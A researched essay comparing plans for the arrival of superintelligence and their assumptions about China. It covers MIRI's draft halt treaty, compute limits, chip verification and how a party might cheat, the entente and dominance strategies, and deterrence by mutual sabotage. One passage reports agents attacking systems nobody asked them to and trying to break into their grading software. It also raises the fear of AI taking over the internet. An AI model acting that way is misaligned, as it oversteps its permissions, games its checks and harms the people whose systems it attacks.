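# Cooperation or rivalry with China: what plans for the transition to superintelligence assume, and the evidence

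## Why plans for superintelligence need a view of China

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has built it, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to, and in the past few years researchers, company heads and policy analysts have published plans for getting through its arrival without a catastrophe. The plans differ on how fast to go, who should be in charge and what to expect from China. Only Chinese developers come close to the American ones, so every plan contains some assumption, stated or not, about what the Chinese government and Chinese companies will do.

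### The terms

Writers differ in how strictly they define "superintelligence". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND research institute, Mazarr uses it more loosely, to mean AI that performs thousands of functions as well as people do and some of them dramatically better. The first definition suggests a single moment of arrival, while Mazarr's kind could arrive piecemeal over years, as he argues it will. American officials have since used the term even more loosely. They call their new AI talks with Beijing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing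 AI* (2026), and seem to mean AI in general.

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Worry about it has grown because these models now help to build their successors. If they take over AI research altogether, the pace of progress will no longer depend on human researchers, and Scher and colleagues think substantially superhuman AI could follow within months or a few years. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process was starting across the industry and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026.

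Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and humans can no longer stop or correct them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that drew on nominees from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name three conditions for it: the systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of these abilities but fell well short of what loss of control would require.

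That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the software grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm, just as misaligned with its makers' intentions, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

Developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from specialized chips. Frontier models need thousands of these chips, and Scher and colleagues put the price of just 16 Nvidia H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Because the chips are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain, a government can hope to count them or withhold them. Scher and colleagues want to count them, while the United States has been withholding them since October 2022, when it introduced the first sweeping export controls, according to The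 Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

Export controls are US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the aim is to limit the capabilities of Chinese AI models. The controls have gaps, and Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei wants Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China. Better algorithms also make withholding chips less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall to about a twenty-seventh in three years.

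### The closest rival

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing frontier AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Amodei more recently gave a similar figure, writing that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (reposted by StanislavKrym in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

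Hardly anyone who wants a pause thinks one that short would be enough to make the technology safe. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), a member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that very low risk would take many years of slower progress (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Even Amodei's shorter figure is at least as long as the American lead, so a slowdown of useful length requires either China's participation or a longer lead.

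China's participation alone would still not be enough. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped and no one enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They regard the two governments as the necessary core of a coalition, with enough combined influence to bring in or hold back other countries. A center at Fudan University in Shanghai also read a proposal for laboratories to pause together as implying that both countries would have to take part.

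People who oppose slowing down start from the same short lead. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His argument depends on a prediction about decisions in Beijing. Many people in American laboratories and in government share the fear behind it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

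But rivalry with China only partly explains why the US is hurrying to develop AI. Axios put companies tied to the AI boom at roughly 40% of the US stock market, and their investors would have reasons to resist a slowdown even without competition from China. The Cairo Review dates the focus on China to 2021 and 2022, when a general concern about misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern about one authoritarian state developing it first.

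### Four families of plan

A halt treaty would stop the development of more capable AI until it can go ahead safely. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have drafted one in which the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, forbids some research and sends inspectors to monitor chips. They think the halt might have to last decades.

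In an entente strategy, a coalition of democracies gains and keeps the lead in AI, then offers others benefits for joining on its terms. Anthropic holds that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", and The Decoder describes an essay in which Amodei wants democracies to share supply chains while denying their adversaries access. In a dominance strategy, the United States tries to outpace China decisively, with or without allies.

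Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in 2025, drawing on nuclear deterrence. As Mazarr explains their idea, no state bids for AI dominance because each expects that its rivals would sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical damage to data centers.

A conditional slowdown, which its advocates often call "pacing", takes effect only if rivals verifiably slow down too. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for one (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Notebookcheck pointed out that they wanted a mechanism ready for use and were not asking anyone to stop yet.

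| Plan | What has to be true of China | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Halt treaty | Its leaders sign, and its laboratories comply, including where inspectors cannot easily look | The halt lasts until a Chinese project catches up |
| Entente or dominance | Its developers stay behind, and its leaders put up with that | The lead vanishes after both sides have raced |
| MAIM | The threat of sabotage deters its leaders, and they stay calm when they suspect an American breakthrough | Sabotage, possibly war |
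| Conditional slowdown | Its developers slow down too, and outsiders can check | The United States speeds up again |

Some of these conditions work against each other. Keeping China behind means denying it chips, and a government that cannot buy chips from its rival may well suspect that a proposal to slow down together is another way of holding it back. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and both arm.

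The families also overlap. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants talks with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which puts him in two rows of the table. Lifland would try the options in order, first pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. He would resume research only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. For him the right plan depends on how China responds, and an American government would have to act before it knew what that response would be.

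### Who decides on AI in China

The table treats China as a single actor, but "China wants" can be shorthand for Xi Jinping's view, a ministry's press statement or a company's ambitions. In Stan's headline, "Beijing" calls Amodei's plan a Cold War script, but the objection came from the commerce ministry, whose responsibilities include export controls.

The Communist Party's top leaders would decide whether to sign a treaty. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, and describes the system from the outside in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* He writes that the Party holds real power even where a state body is formally in charge, and that Party commissions rank above the ministries. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the cyberspace commission. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee, chairs the science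 and technology commission. He Lifeng, a vice-premier, runs the office of the finance and economy commission and is Bessent's usual counterpart.

The level below, which issues nearly all of China's AI regulations, would have to make companies comply. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers models and tests them before release. For years it looked mainly for politically unwelcome content. In about the past two years it has also begun to address cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, and bodies under the agency have begun to address loss of human control. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the ministries. The leadership gave it that role after ChatGPT appeared but never announced the decision, and Sheehan cannot tell how well the coordination works.

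Instructions from China's top leaders reach ministries quickly. Xi Jinping gave directives on AI at a Politburo session on April 25, 2025, and by June 3 the industry ministry had convened its leaders to turn them into a work program, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*.

Whether China stays behind depends heavily on its companies. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called artificial superintelligence the "ultimate goal". The Jamestown Foundation (2025) cites his words among its evidence that the Party-state now regards human-level general AI as attainable and necessary. One executive's speech is weak evidence of the Party-state's view. Chinese companies do work closely with the state, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the national AI plan mobilized private firms along with ministries,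 research institutes and local governments. But Wu also had customers and investors to impress, as his American counterparts do.

In a crisis, the People's Liberation Army would matter more than any regulator. It answers to the Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and has had little visible role in AI diplomacy. The two governments met in Geneva in 2024 for talks that MacCarthy and Schonander describe as centered on military uses of AI. Sheehan's list of the Chinese delegation includes no military body, and as far as he knows, the American delegation had none either. MAIM depends more than the other plans on how soldiers and their commanders interpret an ambiguous event, so the lack of visible military participation is a serious gap for that plan.

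Chinese scientists serve as advisers and sometimes press their government to act. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, were senior advisers to Bengio and colleagues' review. In 2024, foreign contacts told China that it would need an AI safety institute to be considered for a new international network of such institutes. Chinese experts who cared about safety then urged their government to found one, and Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. In this account, the experts and agencies had their own aims and were not simply carrying out a single national plan. The institute became an association of existing organizations, formally outside the government, and it is unclear whether the association has any power that its members lacked before.

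The official talks of September 2026 raise the same difficulty. He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York, China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and AI came up alongside trade. A commerce ministry spokesman later called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two months before the talks, MacCarthy and Schonander had passed on a rumor that Cai Qi might go instead. The choice of envoy affects how far the US can rely on a promise. Sheehan finds that the officials best placed to deal with Americans often lack real power at home, though he calls parts of his own map informed speculation. If He Lifeng agreed to common tests for frontier models, the Cyberspace Administration, which answers to Cai, would probably have to enforce them.

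## The case for a halt treaty that includes China

Nobody can reliably predict what a new AI model will be able to do before training it, so nobody knows which training run would produce one too dangerous to control. Scher (2025), in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compared this to driving toward a cliff in fog, where the driver should brake early because the edge is hidden. People who want a halt treaty think the United States and China should stop development together, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone, whichever country built it.

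The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles and a commentary on the older treaties they draw on. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction, which many experts think is about right, would justify a halt, since governments already take strict precautions against far smaller risks in industries such as nuclear power.

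Other halt proposals give less detail on how two rival governments would police each other. *A Narrow Path* has three phases. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, the first would prevent superintelligence through national agencies, oversight of companies and an international treaty, and the later ones would work toward AI that is both transformative and safe. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes preventing both human-level general AI and superintelligence, and building other things instead. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The statement was a short petition and did not set out how to enforce the ban.

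### How the draft would work

The United States and China would run the agreement as the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would set policy by consensus and appoint the head of a technical body to manage the daily work. In an emergency, the head could change the technical limits for thirty days, but either government could block a lasting change.

Taiwan is awkward for any such arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims it as part of China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying how Taiwan handles nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

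The central rule limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Both countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector present at the data center. Runs below 10²² would be unrestricted. Further training of existing models would face a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations, because the weights of many are public and no one can recall them.

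These limits are tight. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues placed near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the ceiling. They set the ceiling low partly because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models each year with the same amount of computation. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it.

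Someone with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A data center with 100,000 of them could reach the upper one in under three hours, so the agreement depends on knowing where the chips are. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues would start with clusters of more than 10,000 on the first day, get to those above 100 by day 100, and take two years over the rest. (The treaty text allows only 120 days for all of it, which doesn't fit that timetable.)

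Large data centers are hard to hide. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, and the transmission lines that a big cluster needs are visible in satellite images. Inspectors might even visit aluminum smelters to check that none conceals a data center. Scher guesses that about three factories in the world make the main processors, so inspectors could track every new chip that leaves them.

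Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing, since the agreement lets people keep using existing models. One idea is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a large model together must exchange much more data than chips running a finished model, so slow connections would make training impractical while still allowing finished models to run. Scher describes research on such methods as early-stage, and better techniques for training across distant data centers could make this one ineffective.

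Each power would verify compliance with its own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would pass on everything it learned, unfiltered, so neither power would have to take the body's word for anything. In the version Scher presented in August 2025, an international agency did the monitoring. By November, Scher and colleagues had moved most of that work to the two governments.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspicious site within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose only members at the start are China and the United States, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The accuser would then have to rely on its own spies, on sanctions or, as a last resort, on force.

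Limits on computation would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable AI with less of it. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Narrow applications such as medical AI and self-driving cars could continue. American and Chinese officials would check compliance with the research ban by interviewing each other's scientists and placing auditors inside former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and think that only hundreds of them may be critical.

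Verifying compliance with the research ban is one of the plan's weak points, as Scher admitted in his talk. Controlling chips does not solve the problem, because inspectors could count every large data center in China and still miss most innovations in AI algorithms. MIRI cites early research suggesting that about two-thirds of recent ones needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

### What it assumes about China

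The draft assumes that the leaders of both governments come to fear superintelligence, but not that either government trusts the other or means well. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a world in which the treaty might come about, where one of the two powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Either power could become afraid first, but the treaty would require both to be afraid.

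The treaty would then rely on fear rather than trust. Scher points out that a country with nuclear weapons has an advantage over its enemies, whereas one that builds a misaligned superintelligence is destroyed along with them. On this view, China would stop for its own sake, and an American pause would not be a favor to Beijing. A pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months.

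The plan also assumes that the two powers could bring in everyone else. MIRI notes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Countries that joined could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. Those that stayed out would lose access to chips and could face import bans on their AI services, then sanctions and sabotage. The coalition could plausibly keep hardware from them, since American, Taiwanese, Dutch and Korean companies control most of the critical steps in making chips, and China, which would be a member, is making the main effort to replace those companies. The plan is less convincing for algorithms, which a few people could work on anywhere.

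The treaty would let Chinese companies again buy the American-designed AI chips that China badly wants and Washington has withheld since 2022. Members could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking machines, however, would need the consent of both the United States and China, because Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. The treaty would also restrict research into better chipmaking. China would therefore be giving Washington a veto over much of its effort to build its own version of the whole supply chain.

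### Allies who were enemies

People often ask MIRI why rivals would agree to give up so much, and MIRI answers that rivals have done so before. *The Coalition* lists former or current enemies who fought together against a greater danger. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany. The Chinese Communist Party did the same in the 1930s, when it suspended a civil war with the Nationalists to resist Japan. More recently, the United States and Iran both fought Islamic State in Iraq.

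People more often compare AI agreements with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the existing nuclear powers with their weapons and tried to stop others from getting them. A halt would bind the superpowers too, because a superintelligence built in California or Beijing would be as dangerous as one built by a rogue state. MIRI also thinks that deterrence would fail against people who believe superintelligence will bring them unlimited wealth and power, so a coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build one.

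The comparison also makes a larger cost seem reasonable. The Second World War took more than 40% of American GDP at its peak, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less. The Allies also planned for peace while still at war, designing the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods in 1944. The coalition would likewise use the time it gained to prepare for safe superintelligence.

MIRI admits that the AI threat is less clear than an invading army, that it is not really external, and that people could doubt whether it can be defeated. These are large differences. When Churchill promised to help the Soviet Union in June 1941, German troops had already crossed the border, but AI companies are a large part of the American economy and offer their customers something useful. MIRI's list also contains only alliances that formed, so it can't show how often rivals in common danger fail to unite.

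Another problem is that the halt might have to last for decades, while the longest alliance on the list lasted ten years by MIRI's own dates. That alliance was between the Chinese Communists and Nationalists, who then resumed their civil war. The nonproliferation treaty, in force since 1970, is a more encouraging precedent for a long halt. MIRI still borrows many of that treaty's methods, and its *Summary* of the draft compares the agreement to nuclear nonproliferation.

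### What the United States would give up

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This may slightly overstate the loss. American companies could go on running the models they had already trained, and no Chinese company could legally train a new one of the same size, so the gap between existing models might last as long as the halt. The United States would lose the chance to widen that gap or turn it into a lasting advantage. China's government might well object to a halt that begins while it is behind. Some plans for a conditional slowdown deliberately try to keep the American lead, which makes that objection harder to answer.

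Inspections would also put Chinese officials in American data centers, with supervised access to training code and data, and some of what they saw could leak. The draft allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, but Scher and colleagues recognize that other members might find this unfair. They also expect losses for industry and financial markets. The halt would delay any benefits from more capable AI.

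The economic stakes are much larger than they were for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty banning ozone-destroying chemicals that Scher cites as a precedent. Scher puts the market for those chemicals at around $10 billion when governments agreed to the ban. In August 2025 Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. Market size and a company's stock-market value are different measures, but he is surely right that many more people stand to lose money this time.

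Governments could also abuse the powers the treaty gives them. Both governments would have to track researchers, monitor data centers and bring computing power under central oversight at home. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave control of a superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. These safeguards are more reassuring in a country with independent courts than in China, where the Communist Party already has wide powers of surveillance and the treaty would give it a new reason to use them.

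### Would China sign?

No one at MIRI thinks China or the United States would sign the draft tomorrow. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough as of mid-2025. They hope leaders will change their minds once they understand the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that stopping the race is realistic if leaders come to believe in the danger, though it leaves open whether they will. A crisis or a near miss could convince them sooner.

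MIRI sees some grounds for hope in statements by Chinese officials, which it collects in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). They include a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". None of the officials quoted proposes to stop developing more capable AI, and several want rules made through the United Nations, which is very different from a council of two. The statements are stronger evidence that Beijing would talk than that it would agree to a halt.

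In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, and that this is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. If Chinese leaders see AI this way, by signing the treaty they would give up power in return for protection from a danger they may not believe in.

The same goes for Washington. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes President Trump as saying in July 2026 that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". Greminger, who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, considers such talk dangerous. If Trump believes that one side can win the race, he will be hard to persuade that both would lose.

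Scher and colleagues deal with this by proposing an agreement in stages. The two heads of state would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Each country would start tracking its own chips. The two would then set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about major training runs in advance and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems. They would wait until after these steps to negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.

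They offer this as one possible path and don't claim to predict it. The early steps are useful even if the later ones never come, and they would give each government some evidence of whether the other keeps its promises. The steps would also take time. Nuclear arms control advanced over decades, and Scher and colleagues think there may be much less time with AI.

### Would it cheat?

A common objection to the draft treaty is that China would sign it and then start a secret project. MIRI responds by considering whether inspectors could detect such a project and what would happen next, rather than by defending China's record on treaties.

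MIRI expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones. It guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, even 10,000 H100s working together would pass the 10²⁴ ceiling in a little over a day. In a year they could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, not far short of the largest training runs of 2025. In practice, many of the missing chips would be scattered among different owners, and they would gradually wear out. Scher and colleagues also think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000 of them. But a determined government might split its hidden chips between smaller sites, which would slow the computation somewhat.

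Scher worries that each power might hide some chips before the inspectors arrived and ask a few of its best scientists to work in secret, in case the other was doing the same. A long public negotiation would give them more time to prepare.

The plan for catching secret research depends on having few people to watch. MIRI's author guesses that without the top 500 researchers, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. But the plan works only while humans do the research. When MIRI published its reply, the author did not think AI was driving progress yet, but Amodei says that is now changing. A secret project could then manage with fewer experts, and inspectors would have to find out what people were asking existing models to do, which Scher calls a much harder problem.

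Scher and colleagues foresaw that delay would weaken their plan. They considered it safe to let existing models run because, in August 2025, none seemed able to advance AI research much by itself. That judgment is harder to accept after the events of summer 2026. A treaty signed now would probably have to limit how people use the most capable models as well as the training of new ones, and so require more intrusive inspections in both countries.

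MIRI expects that if inspectors caught a violation, frightened governments would act on it. They would pay for better monitoring, insist on access, and eventually threaten to destroy the data centers of a country that could not prove its compliance. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint". Under the draft treaty, members would accept limited strikes of this kind without retaliating. Its main precedents are attacks on facilities in Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. It is difficult to imagine China or the United States keeping a promise not to respond if the other bombed its data centers.

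MIRI can still reply that cheating would be pointless because the winner would die too. That argument persuades only a leader who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled. A leader whose scientists told him they had learned to control it would have a strong reason to cheat, especially if his rivals had all halted their work. For the treaty to last, both governments would have to keep fearing superintelligence through changes of leadership and years of optimistic advice.

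### How would the halt end?

Some critics also want a deal with China but think MIRI's treaty has no exit plan. Many of them prefer a proposal called Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox, in their notes on a podcast interview, describe it as a verified agreement that begins with the United States and China and leaves each country to regulate its own companies. Plan A's supporters would let AI become more capable, slowly and under control, and use it for safety research. They object that MIRI's research ban would hold back safety work too, since researchers learn from studying stronger models and can use them as assistants.

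They also think that a long halt has more time to go wrong. New leaders may take over, other countries may catch up, and one of the two powers may withdraw. Some of Plan A's supporters have tested such agreements in war games and found that they often broke down.

In their draft, Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the halt in place until alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it. The Executive Council would hold a review every three years. Defenders of the treaty add that the council could approve new training whenever someone made a credible case that it was safe, and that the people deciding then will know more than anyone does today.

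Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can help make its successors safe. Scher and colleagues doubt it because they suspect that early human-level systems would be too weak to solve the hardest problems quickly, and that stronger ones would be too dangerous to rely on. No one has shown how wide the range is in which AI is capable enough to help and still controllable, but someone who expects it to be wide enough to be useful will see a long halt as giving up that help.

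Ending or leaving the halt would also be a political problem for the US and China. Lifting it would take both governments' consent, so if one country's scientists thought they had solved alignment and the other's disagreed, the second country could keep the ban in place. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Neither country is likely to give these up in order to leave. Scher and colleagues mention that the two could install switches to shut down each other's chips permanently, which would make leaving harder but would also give each a way to cripple the other.

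A shorter halt would be easier to sustain. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they fear it would not be enough. They want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how long the work will take. Leaders could end it sooner if both sides were satisfied.

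## The case for democracies staying ahead of China

Many people doubt that China would join a halt. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that if companies in democracies stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He thought AI was too valuable for them to give up and saw no way to enforce a ban. If he was right, someone will build superintelligence even if democracies stop, and the remaining question is who builds it first.

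People who accept this favor either an entente of democracies or American dominance.

### Amodei's coalition

Amodei proposed the entente in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mainly about the good that AI could do. He was optimistic about medicine and poverty, but he saw no strong reason to think AI would favor democracy or peace, since better surveillance and propaganda would help autocrats. He wanted democracies to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrived, meaning systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies.

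The coalition would need "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)", so it would secure its own supply chain, build bigger systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick, while offering a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger enemy.

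If all went well, the strategy would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei called it his "current guess" and credited its outline to a forthcoming RAND paper.

In the 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel, he concentrated on the dangers. He asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million members who think about ten times as fast as people. A government that owned the only such datacenter could probably overpower every other government. It could command swarms of armed drones, read everyone's communications, shape its citizens' opinions through personal AI companions and take strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck".

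Amodei put the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might misuse such power, because China combines the second-best AI in the world with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He wrote that he had no animus toward China and that the Chinese people would probably suffer most. He ranked democratic governments second, non-democratic countries with large data centers third, and AI companies fourth, which he admitted was awkward for him to say.

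Unlike people who simply want America to win, he also worries about how democracies might use AI. He would forbid democratic governments to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and he wants more than a handful of people to have a say over any drone army. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses. In the later essay, however, he says less about the bargain with rivals and more about containing them.

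### Plans for American dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner used to work on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than its makers. On June 4, 2024, he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript predicting AI at or above human level as soon as 2027. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis, so he stood to gain if people believed him.

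His chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, states the dominance view most plainly. He argues that superintelligence is a matter of national security, "and the United States must win". He wants allies, and he too ends with an offer to China, but Washington would make it only once China clearly could not catch up. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

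Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, delivered its annual report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" human-level general AI, MeriTalk reported. The commission saw the two countries as "neck and neck" across important technologies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The original Manhattan Project also began as a race, against a German bomb program that turned out to be far from success.

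Dominance became official policy on July 23, 2025, when the White House released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). In its opening lines, quoted by Asia Times, the administration compares the contest to the space race and says that the United States "and its allies" must win. In his own statement, Trump mentions only the United States, which he wants to have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (Global Government Forum, *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*).

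The White House and Aschenbrenner mean different things by winning. Aschenbrenner means reaching superintelligence first and gaining a military lead that no one can challenge. Under the administration's plan, the rewards go to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, wanted the world to keep running on American technology, according to The White House's *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). An official who defines winning as market share has a reason to sell chips to China. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

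### The argument they share

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both start from the claim that superintelligence would give its owner decisive power. Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI could matter as much as the coalition's lead did. He and Amodei also fear that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding submarines that are now hard to detect.

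The Gulf War shows what a generation's lead in weapons can do, but not that a year's lead in AI would produce such a lead. The country ahead in AI would still have to build the new weapons, and China's manufacturing and defense industries are more than twice the size of America's, according to figures Anthropic gave the Senate. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build factories and that superhuman hacking might be enough by itself. Amodei, who is less sure, allows that an attack on the nuclear deterrent may not be feasible but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

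They also argue that the Party would use this power to repress its own people and coerce others. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup, and machines would remove that check. As evidence of repression at home, both cite the Party's treatment of the Uyghurs, and Aschenbrenner adds its suppression of freedom in Hong Kong. They have less evidence for conquest abroad. Aschenbrenner points to Beijing's threats against Taiwan but also writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP".

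The argument also requires that China won't bind itself to a treaty. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that feared superintelligence would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a cheater who built a few more would have gained little. He compares an AI treaty to a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which the first to cheat could gain an overwhelming advantage. MIRI replies that a cheater who built an uncontrollable superintelligence would gain nothing, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

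The last step in the argument is that a lead over China would let democracies develop AI more safely. Aschenbrenner expects a dangerous period in which AI rapidly improves itself, and he thinks developers may have to pause during it or turn much of their computing power over to safety research. In his view, a country with a rival close behind would not risk slowing down, but one with a healthy lead could give up part of it to do so. Amodei similarly wants democracies to gain a lead that they can use to build AI more carefully.

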